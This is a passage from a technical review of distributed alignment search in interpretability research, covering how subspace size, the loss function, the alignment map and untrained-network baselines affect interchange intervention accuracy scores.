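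*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports both scores for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, swapping either a 199-dimensional component or the whole 768-dimensional state. In one experiment, the network kept the base's answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of the component swaps and 98.33% to 99.52% of the full swaps. The component swap was therefore only slightly more selective on this measure, which its score alone would not have shown.

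### How a part can exceed the whole

When the source's answer is the target, subspace interventions often score higher than a full copy in published results, even though the whole state contains every subspace. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. The score is the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and it is not capped at 100%.

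The explanation is geometric. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the log odds rise by the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. A full copy raises them by 1. Now swap only along the direction (0.924, 0.383), which is tilted 22.5 degrees from the difference. The swap keeps the part of the difference along this direction:

| | Change in the hidden state | Change in the log odds |
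|---|---|---|
| Full copy | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Swap along the tilted direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Part left out | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The base and source have the same second coordinate, but the swap changes it because it replaces only the part of the state along a tilted line. The output responds to this change, which would have been cancelled if the rest of the state had been swapped too.

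More generally, let θ be the angle between the average difference and the direction to which the output responds. If all pairs share one such direction and the output responds roughly linearly, the best one-dimensional swap has

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of a full copy. At 45 degrees, the angle in the example, this is 1.207. At 79.7 degrees, the median that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at the readout, it is about 3.3. For tasks with two possible answers, the angle in the training pairs predicted the largest effect to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which caps its outputs and fits the linear theory less well.)

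### The objective decides how far the swap goes

The geometry makes a larger effect possible, and the loss determines whether DAS optimizes for it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises above its value on the source itself, so minimizing it favors overshooting.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the loss. They used fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names. The target was always the source's own answer. They trained one-dimensional swaps at the readout, starting from the same directions for each loss, and kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough data and a clear effect.

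When trained with cross-entropy, the swap had a significantly larger effect than the full copy in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full copy's, depending on the model. When trained instead to match the full copy's effect on each pair, the swap came within a median of 3.0% of that effect. A third loss, which compares the output with the source's whole next-token distribution, gave median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times the full copy's.

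The failures also fit this account. In 28 combinations, some direction could exceed the full copy but the one trained with cross-entropy did not. In 27 of these, the base answer was "ever". The models typically gave that word a probability below 1%, so lowering it further would have barely reduced the cross-entropy, though it would have greatly increased the log odds.

A full copy may also transfer a second feature that pulls the output back, in which case DAS is right to leave that feature out. This could happen in CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the subject's noun changes along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs in which only the number changes, and DAS trained with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than the full copy in all 84 combinations of model and task. The excess also remained on held-out pairs, but it often vanished when the test sentences had a different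 construction or template. In two sets of such tests, the median effects were 0.45 and 0.83 times that of the full copy.

IIA shows only part of the excess, because it doesn't register improvement in answers that are already right. In 555 of the 1,103 combinations where the swap beat the full copy on cross-entropy, it also produced the source's answer significantly more often. The full copy's accuracy at the readout is the network's own accuracy on the sources, so these swaps were more accurate than the network itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that Sutter and colleagues had noticed the same thing with linear alignment maps.

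### The same comparison inside the network

In earlier layers, most places are not complete cuts, so the effect of a full copy has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models of up to about a billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. One-dimensional DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the full copy at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though a full copy had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of those changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

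Much of the excess came through attention. In the film review, copying the verb's whole state at layer 10 produced about 9% of the total effect, while the learned direction produced 86%. The learned direction made the last word attend more to the verb. Holding the later attention patterns at their base values reduced the learned effect to 9%.

The loss mattered here too. A swap trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input had a larger effect than the local full copy, by a median of 9% of the whole-input effect, while one trained to match the local full copy came close to it. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting every learned effect with the full copy's effect at the same place. If the full copy does nothing there, they recommend not counting the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. Their comparison measures the size of an effect, so passing it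 doesn't prove that a direction represents the variable.

### Subspace size and the excess

All the swaps inside the network used subspaces of size k = 1. At the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained larger subspaces, and the excess over the full copy did not shrink. Among the combinations where a subspace of the given size could exceed the full copy, swaps trained with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of 1,124 at k = 1 and in 1,127 of 1,148 at k = 64. For swaps trained to match the full copy, each model's median effect stayed between 0.94 and 1.00 times that of the full copy at every size.

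The linear theory predicts this when all pairs share one output direction, because the largest possible effect then stays above the full copy's until k = d, when the whole state is replaced. Replacing 90% of the dimensions need not bring the result any closer to a full copy than replacing one does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also calculate what happens if the swap stays one-dimensional and only the freedom of the search changes. At width 2,048, they confine the search to an eight-dimensional subspace that contains the direction of the average difference and seven random directions. The largest effects, as multiples of the full copy's, are then:

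| Angle θ | Search within 8 dimensions | Search within all 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.003 | 1.50 |
| 80° | 1.03 | 3.38 |
| 85° | 1.10 | 6.24 |

Both searches replace one dimension, so the gap between the columns comes entirely from the choice of directions. These values are theoretical, not measured on trained networks, but they cleanly separate the two effects of subspace size. The excess appears only when the search can tilt towards the output direction, and seven random directions allow very little tilt.

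## How researchers choose the subspace size

Each DAS score is for one subspace size, k, which researchers choose in different ways. Some run the search at several sizes and publish every score. Others derive the size from the number of values the variable can take, set it to a fixed share of the network's width, or let gradient descent adjust it together with the rotation. The resulting sizes can differ widely. For the same true-or-false variable in GPT-2, a small language model, two papers between them used 1, 32 and about 114 dimensions.

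### Trying several sizes

Geiger and colleagues ran a separate search at each of three sizes. On the hierarchical equality task, the first hidden layer gave these IIA scores:

| Width d | Size k per variable | Dimensions replaced in a double swap | Both equalities | Left equality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
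| 32 | 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 16 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A sweep like this needs no theory about the variable, and it lets readers see how much of the score depends on k. At width 16, going from one dimension per variable to two raised the IIA for both equalities by 9 points. Six more dimensions per variable added another 3. The 0.97 at k = 2 is arguably better evidence than the perfect score, because a double swap then leaves 12 of the 16 dimensions at the base's values instead of none. (The best group of neighbouring neurons scored only 0.60, so even the smallest rotated subspaces did much better than neurons.)

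At width 16 and k = 8, the IIA was 1.00 for both equalities together but 0.90 for the left equality alone, even though the latter is the weaker claim. The examples for the two-variable algorithm included swaps of a single variable. So if both searches used the same trained network, that layer must contain an 8-dimensional subspace that transfers the left equality almost perfectly. The search for the left equality alone evidently did not find it in any of the three runs. The scores in a sweep are therefore lower bounds on what a subspace of each size can do, and a change between two sizes may come from the search rather than the size.

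Sweeps also skip most sizes, because each size needs its own search. Wu and colleagues report that each of their searches on Alpaca took about an hour and a half. At that rate, trying all 4,096 sizes at a single layer and token would take about 256 days on one GPU. They warn that a hand-picked subset of sizes "risks missing genuine structure".

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, ran a finer sweep. It tried seven sizes from 1 to 32 on four models, and each model scored best with five dimensions or fewer. But the scores varied little across sizes. They ranged from 0.935 to 0.944 for Llama-3B and from 0.906 to 0.927 for Mistral-7B, so the exact location of the peak means little. The sweep does show that 32 dimensions did no better than one or two.

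For those scores, the study also used a classifier's AUC instead of IIA. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct sample above a random incorrect one. The study extracted hidden states in advance, swapped a subspace between correct and incorrect samples, and trained the subspace so that the swap would flip the classifier's prediction. It never ran the language model on the edited states, so the sweep measures how many dimensions a classifier needs, which may differ from how many the language model uses.

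### What else fits in a large subspace

The second sweep by Geiger and colleagues used MoNLI, a language-inference dataset, and the fine-tuned BERT model of width 768. In a typical example, a premise about someone in a taxi entails the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The algorithm's two variables are therefore negation and the relation between the two words, which the paper calls lexical entailment.

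At layer 9, the scores were:

| Size k per variable | Negation and lexical entailment | Lexical entailment only | Word identity inside the entailment subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two-variable algorithm needed 256 dimensions per variable to reach a perfect score. Lexical entailment alone scored 1.00 at the smallest size in the sweep, so the sweep doesn't show how small a subspace would be enough for it.

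The last column comes from a follow-up test. Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had learned for lexical entailment and trained a second rotation inside that subspace to look for a part half as large that held the identity of a word. They found one at every size. They describe what had looked like a stored relation between two words as a "data structure" containing the words themselves.

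IIA cannot distinguish a subspace that stores the entailment relation from one that stores the two words. If a swap copies both words from the source, the later layers can compute the source's entailment relation from them, and the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm need not be wrong about BERT as a whole, because the network may well compute the relation in a later layer, but it is doubtful that layer 9 already stores it.

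The same follow-up test gave a different result on the equality network. Inside the subspace for the left equality, the search for the first item's identity scored 0.50 or 0.51 at every size, which is chance level. Both networks had perfect or near-perfect alignments, but the subspace appeared to hold the relation without the items only in the equality network.

A true-or-false variable carries one bit, but a 64-dimensional subspace can hold far more. If the subspace size k is large, the search can therefore succeed by finding the values used to compute the variable rather than the variable itself. Splitting the learned subspace is a useful check, but researchers will only find the contents they think to look for.

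### A size derived from the variable

Some researchers choose k based on the values the variable can take. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* for a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification. A typical sentence says that Mary and John went to a store, then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One variable is whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second in the opening clause. It has two values, so they gave it one dimension. Another variable is the name that completes the sentence, for which they used 20 names and 20 dimensions.

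If a network stores each of m values as a fixed vector, the differences between those vectors span at most m − 1 dimensions, so the subspace needs at most that many. One dimension is enough for two values, and 19 are enough for 20 names. The network might use fewer. For example, it could place the 20 names on a circle, which takes only two dimensions.

This rule has the advantage that nobody chooses k by looking at the scores. It also tends to keep the number of free parameters in the search small. At width 768, a one-dimensional subspace has 767 free parameters and a 20-dimensional subspace has 14,960, compared with 147,456 for a 384-dimensional subspace.

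The assumption of fixed vectors is weak because a network may encode "came first" along one direction in some sentences and another in others, and then no single line can transfer the variable everywhere. In their reply, Wu and colleagues concede that one dimension is not always enough for a variable with two values. Their one-dimensional search reached an IIA of about 70% after layer 8 of GPT-2, well below the model's accuracy on the task. The gap could be due to k = 1, the search, or a wrong hypothesis, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

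### A fixed share of the width

Researchers can also give the variable the same fraction of the dimensions in every network, such as half. This makes sense when the experiment isn't about subspace size. Sutter and colleagues kept k at 8 of 16 dimensions while comparing alignment maps of different complexity during the training of the equality network, so any change in IIA came from the map or the training.

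In a separate experiment, they also varied k, using a simple non-linear map on the trained network. IIA rose with the size of both the map and the subspace. Holding k fixed therefore removes a real source of variation, but the result still depends on the value the researcher chose.

Using a fixed share also makes networks of different widths seem more alike than they are. Half of a 16-dimensional state is 8 dimensions, and the search for one variable has 64 free parameters. Half of a 4,096-dimensional state is 2,048 dimensions, and the search has about 4.2 million free parameters. A random subspace replaces the same expected share in both networks, but the search in the wide one has about 65,000 times as many free parameters. There is also no obvious reason why a carry digit or an equality should need 256 times as many dimensions in a wider network.

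### Learning the size with the rotation

Wu and colleagues designed Boundless DAS to avoid choosing k by hand. The difficulty is that gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and a coordinate is normally either swapped or not. Boundless DAS replaces this hard choice with a soft mask. Each variable owns the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and coordinate i gets the weight

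$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The coordinate's new value is $m_i$ times the source's value plus $1-m_i$ times the base's. The boundaries are trainable, and the temperature β controls how gradual the edges are.

Suppose $b_1$ is 0 and $b_2$ is 300. At β = 50, coordinate 200 takes about 87% of its new value from the source, coordinate 300 takes half, and coordinate 400 takes 12%. Moving $b_2$ changes all of these weights slightly, so training can use the gradient of the loss to adjust $b_2$. At β = 0.1, coordinate 200 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 400 entirely from the base. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training and rounded the weights to 0 or 1 for testing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also lowers the temperature of a soft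 mask until it becomes a hard one.

Wu and colleagues' published objective contains only the cross-entropy, with no term that rewards a small subspace. In their 2024 reply, they add a "boundary loss" with a weight of 2.0, against 1.0 for the cross-entropy, presumably to penalize large subspaces. With a penalty of λ per dimension, keeping a dimension reduces the total loss only if that dimension lowers the cross-entropy by more than λ. The researcher then influences k by choosing λ instead of setting k directly.

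#### Results on Alpaca

The original test was a pricing task. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and then states a price. Alpaca answered 85% of such prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Variables stored by the algorithm | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
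| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 |
| The two limits together, as one interval | 0.72 |

The last two algorithms do even worse than they appear to in the table, because a random rotation scores about 0.60 for them and about 0.50 for the others. The learned subspaces also worked on prompts outside their training data. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51.

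Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs to see which subspace sizes the method learned. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the hidden state, or roughly 205 to 410 dimensions, and the IIA stayed stable while the subspace shrank. In the unsuccessful runs, the subspace shrank to nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that a variable needs only a small fraction of the hidden state.

That is good evidence against whole-state replacement, at least if the differences between hidden states are not concentrated in those few hundred dimensions. It is weaker evidence against a spurious fit found by a flexible search, because a 205-dimensional subspace at width 4,096 has about 800,000 free parameters and the training set had 20,000 examples. The transfer to new limits is stronger evidence against such a fit.

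#### Larger learned sizes

Later experiments produced larger subspaces. In their 2024 experiments on GPT-2, Wu and colleagues started the learned subspace at half the width, 384 of 768 dimensions. For the position of the repeated name, the search ended at 14.88% of the width in one layer, or about 114 dimensions. For the name that completes the sentence, it ended at 46.87%, or about 360.

The 114 dimensions that Boundless DAS learned for name position are hard to interpret as the size of the variable. According to the paper, a search with a single direction did about as well, so the learned size was far larger than necessary, even with a boundary loss. Boundless DAS also spread the subspace much more evenly over the model's attention heads, which made the most important heads harder to identify. For the completing name, Boundless DAS improved on the 20-dimensional search, but the 360 dimensions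 it learned are close to the 384 it started with.

Dalton's searches for a carry digit also ended near the middle, at 52.2% and 51.3% of the width. Neither subspace worked, even on the pairs used to choose between runs, where swaps succeeded 3.1% and 9.4% of the time. If those searches also started at half the width, the final sizes may reflect the starting point more than the carry. Unlike the failed searches on Alpaca, these did not shrink the subspace to nothing.

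Boundless DAS learns the subspace size k, which saves a great deal of computing time and removes a manual choice. But it can choose among subspaces of every size, so a high IIA from a learned size comes from a wider search than the same IIA from a size fixed in advance.

### Sizes in a shared benchmark

A benchmark has to settle on sizes that others will compare themselves with. For its DAS baseline, *MIB* sets k separately for each kind of variable:

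| Variable | Size k | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 16 | none |
| Carry digit in addition | 16 | none |
| Identity and position of the repeated name | 32 | none |
| Letter of the right answer | half the width | vectors for tokens need more dimensions |
| Country, continent or language of a city | one eighth of the width | earlier experiments on the same task |

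*MIB* provides validation data for tuning such settings, but its developers did not search exhaustively for the best ones. The sizes are reasonable starting points, not measurements of how many dimensions each variable takes up. For instance, *MIB* uses 32 dimensions for the position of the repeated name, while Wu and colleagues used one and Boundless DAS gave about 114. The places in the network differ somewhat (*MIB* uses the outputs of four attention heads), but that hardly explains such a range for a variable with two values.

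Variables are harder to compare when their subspaces differ in size. On the colour questions, the DAS scores averaged over layers were between 86% and 95% for the letter of the right answer, but only 77% or 78% for its position. Part of this gap may come from the difference in k, since the search for the letter had between 448 and 2,048 dimensions, depending on the model, and the search for the position had 16. The letter may also be easier to isolate.

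*MIB* trained on about 300 examples for these questions, so the differences between the states being swapped span at most about 300 dimensions. In every model, some subspace of half the width contains all these differences, and swapping it would copy the full state on every training example. DAS evidently did something else in many layers, because its average was well above that of copying the full state, which scored between 35% and 77%. Copying the full state is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the DAS scores. This doesn't address how freely the search can choose a subspace, which is greatest at half the width.

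The benchmark's ranking does not account for k. A method that needs 2,000 dimensions ranks the same as one that needs two if their IIA is equal.

### What an extra dimension should buy

In its other track, which covers circuits, *MIB* scores each method across a range of sizes, so nobody has to pick a single one. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. The benchmark tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and measures how much of the behaviour each circuit preserves. The method's score is the area under the curve of preservation against size, or the area between that curve and perfect preservation.

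Researchers could summarise a DAS sweep in the same way, by the area under the curve of IIA against k/d. On a linear scale, however, sizes above half the width would take up half of the horizontal axis and sizes below 10% of the width only a tenth, so the score would depend mostly on the swaps that replace most of the state.

The problem is older than DAS. Sutter and colleagues compare it to a debate about probes, the classifiers trained on hidden states. A more powerful probe usually scores higher, but it may have learned the task itself instead of finding something the network had already computed. One response was to compare each probe with a probe trained on arbitrary labels. Two others, both from 2020, tried to assess accuracy and complexity together.

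Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both, which gives a Pareto curve. Applying this to the DAS sweeps eliminates some settings. In layer 11 of BERT, k = 256 scored 0.86 for the two-variable algorithm, worse than the 0.91 at k = 64, so the larger subspace drops out. For lexical entailment at layer 9, all three sizes scored 1.00, so only the smallest, k = 64, remains. But in the equality network of width 16, the scores rose with subspace size from 0.88 to 0.97 to 1.00, so all three sizes stay on the curve. The curve shows how much accuracy improves with each increase in size, but not whether the improvement justifies the larger subspace.

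The price also depends on the unit. These are the steps in the two sweeps for algorithms with two variables, from the first layer of the equality network and layer 9 of BERT:

| Increase in k per variable | Gain in IIA | Extra share of the state replaced in a double swap | Extra free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, 1 to 2 | 9 points | 12.5% | 23 |
| Equality, 2 to 8 | 3 points | 75% | 12 |
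| MoNLI, 64 to 128 | 3 points | 16.7% | 61,440 |
| MoNLI, 128 to 256 | 1 point | 33.3% | 49,152 |

Increasing the subspace size from 2 to 8 in the equality network replaces much more of the network's state, but it adds the fewest free parameters of the four steps. Researchers who chose a size using only one of these measures would miss the other.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring a probe's accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits. In their setup, a sender transmits a dataset's correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A good probe makes the labels more predictable, so they take fewer bits to send, but the sender must also describe the probe. The description length is the total number of bits sent. A more complex probe is worth using only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds.

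A rough description-length measure for DAS counts about ½ log₂ n bits for each free parameter, where n is the number of examples. Each rotation in the equality experiment was trained on 640,000 examples, which gives just under 10 bits per parameter. Going from k = 2 to k = 8 adds 12 parameters, or about 116 bits. Raising the accuracy on true-or-false answers from 97% to nearly 100% shortens the description by around 100,000 bits. The largest subspace therefore scores far better by this measure, although a double swap then replaces the entire layer.

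The same calculation rules out the successful subspaces in the Alpaca study. Sending 20,000 yes-or-no answers takes at most 20,000 bits, so no subspace can save more than that, and describing a 205-dimensional subspace would take about 5.7 million bits. The equality study had 10,000 examples for each free parameter, while the Alpaca study had about 40 free parameters for each example. A more careful code would use fewer bits for numbers that need little precision, which would make the Alpaca result look better. It would not change the outcome for the equality network, because description length penalizes only the freedom of the search, not how much of the base's state the swap replaces.

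Sutter and colleagues write that the probing literature "never solved" this trade-off, and they recommend deciding case by case which alignment maps to allow. They are mainly concerned with the form of the map, but the same difficulty applies to the subspace size k when the map is linear. How heavily to penalize each added dimension depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A large subspace does little harm to the claim that a layer contains enough information for later layers to work out an equality, but every extra dimension weakens the claim that the network stores the equality separately from everything else.

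Researchers would benefit from trained networks in which the correct size is known. For its circuit track, *MIB* trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit, so that it could check directly which connections each method had found. Its track for variables has no such reference, so there is no way to check whether a weight of 2.0 on the boundary loss is too high or too low.

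## Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers can't check a subspace learned from a trained network against a known answer, because the search is meant to find that answer. But they know in advance that an untrained network hasn't learned any of the algorithm's variables, because its weights are still random. Running DAS on an untrained network therefore shows how high an IIA the search can reach when there are no learned variables to find.

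### The argument step by step

1. An untrained network has never seen the task and answers at chance. Every candidate algorithm solves the task, so the network isn't running any of them.
2. If the network isn't running the algorithm, no part of its hidden state plays the role of the variable in normal operation. An IIA above chance is then a spurious alignment.
3. The search on the untrained network uses the same algorithm, data, place, subspace size k and type of alignment map as the search on the trained one. The weights stay frozen in both cases, so the search must have added whatever exceeds chance.
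4. The search could add about as much on the trained network.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The fourth is an assumption, and one of the language model experiments is evidence against it.

A trained network that gets the answers wrong would be a less reliable substitute in step 1. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 pricing prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly and tested the two-variable algorithm on them. The best IIA was still 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer, an explanation that cannot apply to a network with random weights.

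### Copying the whole state gives chance

After whole-state replacement (k = d), a network gives its own answer on the source. In an untrained network, that answer has nothing to do with the correct one. Suppose the network outputs True on a share q of its inputs, regardless of what is correct, and the algorithm predicts True for half the pairs. The expected agreement is

$$q\cdot\tfrac12+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

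A full copy therefore scores 50% on an untrained network, even for a hypothesis on which it would score 100% after training. Leaving the base unchanged (k = 0) also scores 50%, because the output is still the network's own answer. Neither result depends on the map being linear, since applying any invertible map to a state and then undoing it gives the same state back.

An untrained network thus scores at chance at both ends of the range of sizes, which are also the two sizes at which the number of free parameters, k(d − k), is zero. Any gain in between must come from the choice of subspace, because moving the state closer to the source's doesn't bring the output any closer to the algorithm's prediction. (A double swap from two sources is an exception, because the search can still have an effect when the two blocks fill the whole layer.)

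The untrained baseline measures how well the subspace search can score on a network that hasn't learned the task, but it doesn't show whether the intervention replaces the whole hidden state. A subspace could score 50% on the untrained network and 100% on the trained one because it copies the whole state, so researchers also need to measure the score from copying the full state in the trained network.

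### Random networks of growing width

Geiger and colleagues tried this baseline on the hierarchical equality task. They ran DAS on random networks with increasingly wide hidden layers, keeping the input at 16 numbers. In small networks, DAS did no better than chance (50%). In very wide networks, the IIA rose with the width.

They found the result reassuring, which seems fair for their own equality networks. Those networks had widths of 16 and 32, and if the search gains nothing on small random networks, its freedom can't explain much of an IIA between 88% and 100%.

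The trend is less reassuring for work on wide networks. The text doesn't give the subspace sizes for these runs, but the share of the state that the swap replaces is unlikely to explain the rise. For a random subspace, the expected share is k/d, which fell if k stayed the same as the networks grew and stayed constant if k was a fixed fraction of the width.

At least two other things grow with width. One is the number of free parameters in the search. A subspace with half the layer's dimensions has 64 when d is 16 and 262,144 when d is 1,024. The other is the variety of functions the neurons compute. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to a random mixture of the same 16 inputs, so with enough neurons, some combination will probably track an equality fairly well by accident. Either could make a spurious alignment easier to find, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

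Language models often have widths in the thousands, but their hidden states can also depend on much longer inputs, so the width at which the search starts to succeed with 16 input numbers doesn't directly apply to them.

### An untrained LLaMA

Wu and colleagues tested the baseline at width 4,096. Alpaca is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, so they took a LLaMA-7B with random weights and ran Boundless DAS on its first layer, using the pricing task. The untrained model got almost no prompts right, because it could output any token in its vocabulary and rarely produced "yes" or "no".

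The IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token position. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. At the best positions, the search found a subspace that shifts probability to "yes" or "no" but doesn't distinguish the cases that call for "yes" from those that call for "no".

Whether the search failed depends on the baseline. Against 66%, it added at most three points. But the untrained model's own accuracy was near zero, so copying its whole state would also have scored near zero. Against that baseline, the search added more than 60 points. It had learned to steer the output towards an allowed answer without learning anything about prices. Wu and colleagues could steer the model towards "dog" and "give" equally well.

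They then repeated the checks that the alignment on the trained Alpaca had passed, such as new price limits and irrelevant text before the question. The alignment on the untrained model dropped to 0% on all of them, and also on a second LLaMA with different random weights. That last result is weak evidence, because a rotation is fitted to the axes of one network and wouldn't normally carry over to a separately trained network either. The failures on new prompts are better evidence, since only the inputs changed.

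Wu and colleagues conclude that the structure they found in the untrained model arose by chance. They add that very large models may be more prone to such chance structure, which fits the trend in the random equality networks.

### Non-linear maps on small untrained networks

In these experiments the map was always a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also tried non-linear maps, using a reversible residual network (RevNet). Each block of a RevNet splits the vector into two halves and adds to each half a function of the other, computed by a small neural network. Subtracting the same quantities undoes the change, so the map is invertible however complicated those functions are. Adding more blocks, or making the small networks wider, gives a more complex map.

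Their equality network had width 16, and they gave each of the two equalities a block of 8 coordinates. With the most complex map, the IIA in the first hidden layer was above 80% before the network was trained. This is the best of five runs, scored on inputs held out from the map's training data. With simpler maps, the IIA rose only gradually as the network learned the task. All the maps replaced the same number of coordinates, so the differences in IIA come from the form of the map, not k.

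The pattern was similar for other subspace sizes and layers. In untrained networks, Sutter and colleagues found alignments more easily in later layers, perhaps because fewer random layers separate the swap from the output. Rotations on the trained network had shown the opposite order, scoring best in the first layer and near chance in the third.

They found similar results on a second task, which has six items in three pairs. The answer is True if the first two pairs both match or the last two pairs both match. For two algorithms that solve this task, non-linear maps often reached an IIA above 80% on untrained networks of width 24.

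An untrained network can thus have a high IIA at a modest width and an ordinary subspace size if the map is flexible enough. The count k(d − k) doesn't apply to these maps, because a RevNet can bend a subspace as well as tilt it.

### Indirect object identification

The language-model experiments use *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model has to name the person who receives something. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues count only the first tokens of the two names as possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

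If A is the first person named and B the second, the names, including the answer, come in the order ABBA when B is the giver, as in the example, and ABAB when A is. The hypothesised algorithm stores which pattern the sentence follows, and outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB.

In another swap, the mango sentence is the base and a sentence with the ABAB pattern is the source. The algorithm keeps the base's names but uses the source's pattern, so it outputs the second name, "Kristi". The swap passes if the language model also ranks "Kristi" higher than the other name. This prediction is demanding because the source may name two different people, so the subspace has to carry over the pattern without the names.

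Sutter and colleagues ran the test on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and intervened at the middle layer. The subspace always took up half the width, or 512 of 1,024 dimensions in the largest model. They trained the maps for two passes over a million interventions.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised language models of all four sizes. By this measure, every untrained model implemented an algorithm that tells the two patterns apart, although none could do the task.

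The two smaller models had a lower non-linear IIA after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information. Whatever the cause, these models contradict the fourth step of the argument, because the search did better on random weights than on trained ones.

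If a trained network has an IIA of 95% and an untrained one 80%, researchers therefore can't subtract and treat the remaining 15 points as real. The search may have contributed more than 30 points on the trained network, or almost none. But the untrained network's 80% shows that this kind of search can reach a high IIA without the algorithm, so the 95% is weak evidence by itself.

### Rotations and non-linear maps through training

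The Pythia checkpoints also show what happens between random weights and a finished model. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right at around training step 3,000. The results depended on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 blocks | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained model |
| RevNet with 4 blocks | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
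| RevNets with 1 or 2 blocks | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Near-perfect only in the fully trained model |

Sutter and colleagues think the dip at step 1,000 may come from a phase in which the model predicts mainly from word frequencies. If its output then hardly depends on the context, interventions through a map can do little to change that output. A map can therefore score low on a partly trained network because the network is unresponsive, whether or not the map is safe to use.

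With a rotation, the IIA roughly follows the model's accuracy, but with 8 blocks it can't be used to tell when the model learned the task. The rotation result is the most direct evidence here about subspace size in linear searches. At k = 512 and width 1,024, a linear search has as much freedom as it can have at that width, yet its IIA on the untrained model was still far from perfect. A large subspace is therefore not sufficient for a near-perfect IIA, at least for this model and task.

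Sutter and colleagues note that the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy and suggest that the rotation may have partly learned the task. Rotations also scored above chance on the very wide random networks in the equality experiment. The two experiments differ in architecture, task and input, so we can't use them to determine the width or subspace size at which a linear search becomes unreliable.

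IIA also does not always rise as a network learns. In the small equality network, Sutter and colleagues found some alignment with the first-item algorithm during the first half of training, mostly in the third layer, but this alignment weakened in the second half. Someone who analysed only an early checkpoint might conclude that the network stores the first item.

### Does the map just memorise?

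Critics can object that an untrained network isn't empty. Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs at every layer, counting all token positions together. A flexible map could therefore recognise each input from its activations and memorise which way to push the output. On this view, a perfect score on an untrained model shows that the map has a good memory, and it needn't cast doubt on an alignment that works on new material. (Their theorem that unrestricted maps can align any algorithm also guarantees nothing about new inputs.)

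Sutter and colleagues tested this by changing the names. In the main experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training data and the test data, but the same names could. They repeated the search on the 410-million-parameter model with one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing:

| Model | Non-linear map, new names | Rotation, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No alignment | No alignment |
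| Fully trained | Perfect | Reasonably high |

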